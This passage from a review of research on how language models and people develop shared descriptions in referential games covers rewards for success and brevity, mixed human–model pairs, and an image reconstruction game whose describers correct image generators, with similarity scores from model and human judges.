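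Both parts of the reward, success and brevity, were necessary. A speaker trained only for success learned to reuse its words and was more accurate than the speaker trained for both goals, but its messages grew 7% longer over the game. When a speaker was trained only for brevity, GPT-5-mini, acting as the listener, did barely better than chance. The combined reward also worked with Pixtral-12B, although its messages shortened by only 13%.

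Vaduguru and colleagues used no human examples of partners shortening their descriptions, but they did prepare the models with separate human captions and tangram descriptions. The models had also learned English in pretraining. In the simulated games, they developed a way of using English over time that also worked with people, unlike the short names that GPT-5 could use with its own copies. The games were easier, though, with four candidates instead of ten, and the trained model was always the speaker.

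In *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), human pairs, pairs of Llama 3 70B agents and mixed pairs played a referential game with an artificial language. All three kinds of pair developed vocabularies that let them communicate reliably. According to Carmeli and colleagues, the mixed pairs' vocabularies were closer to human ones.

This seems to conflict with the poor results of mixed pairs in the tangram and basket games. But Llama received lists of attributes instead of pictures, so it didn't have to see a shape the way a person would. The contrast is consistent with Jones and colleagues' view that people and models interpret pictures differently, although the games differ in many other ways.

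### When the describer can see the mistake

Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues (2026), in *The Image Reconstruction Game*, made the listener's interpretation visible by having it draw. In most referential games, a correct guess hides whatever the listener misunderstood along the way. Here, a describer sees the target picture and describes it to an image generator, which never sees the target. The describer then compares the result with the original and sends a correction, such as an instruction to make a circle much smaller. This continues until the describer is satisfied or ten turns have passed.

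The describers were GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B, and the generators were GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 3.1 Nano Banana. Each combination worked on 140 pictures, including charts, function graphs, geometric figures and photographs. Three models, two of which had also been describers, rated how similar the drawings were to the targets on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Describer | Generator | Rated by GPT-5.2 | Rated by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Rated by Qwen3-VL |
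|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | GPT-Image-1.5 | 6.69 | 6.66 | 7.25 |
| Qwen3-VL | Gemini 3.1 | 7.02 | 6.94 | 7.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-Image-1.5 | 7.09 | 6.69 | 7.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 | 8.09 | 7.68 | 8.29 |

The table only partly supports Hakimov and colleagues' conclusion that the describer matters most. Replacing Qwen3-VL with GPT-5.2 as the describer raised the scores by 0.7 to 1.1 points when Gemini drew the pictures, but by at most 0.4 when GPT-Image-1.5 did. In Claude's ratings, the choice of generator made more difference overall than the choice of describer.

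The effect of corrections also depended on the models. With Gemini as the generator, the drawings tended to improve over the turns. With GPT-5.2 and GPT-Image-1.5, the last drawing scored higher than the first in only 18% of games and lower in 32%. A generator may fix one shape while spoiling another. Qwen3-VL usually stopped after its first description, so its partners had few corrections to work with. Its descriptions mostly covered colour and shape, while GPT-5.2 also used numbers, coordinates and comparisons, and acknowledged what the generator had got right.

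Drawings improved more often during the conversation when messages were shorter. When GPT-5.2 was limited to 10 tokens per turn, 64% of the final drawings by GPT-Image-1.5 were better than the first attempt, compared with 43% at 50 tokens and 18% at the usual 200. The final drawings were still better with longer messages, because the first attempt was already detailed. Improvement during a conversation is therefore a poor measure of how well the partners end up understanding each other.

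The scores are uncertain. Three of the researchers rated the drawings from GPT-5.2 and GPT-Image-1.5 and gave them much lower marks than the models had. When asked whether the first or last drawing was closer to the target, people and the best automatic judge agreed in only 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The generators also draw a somewhat different picture each time, and the researchers could not control this randomness. Comparing the corrected drawings with several generated from the first description alone would show how much the describer gained from seeing the mistakes.
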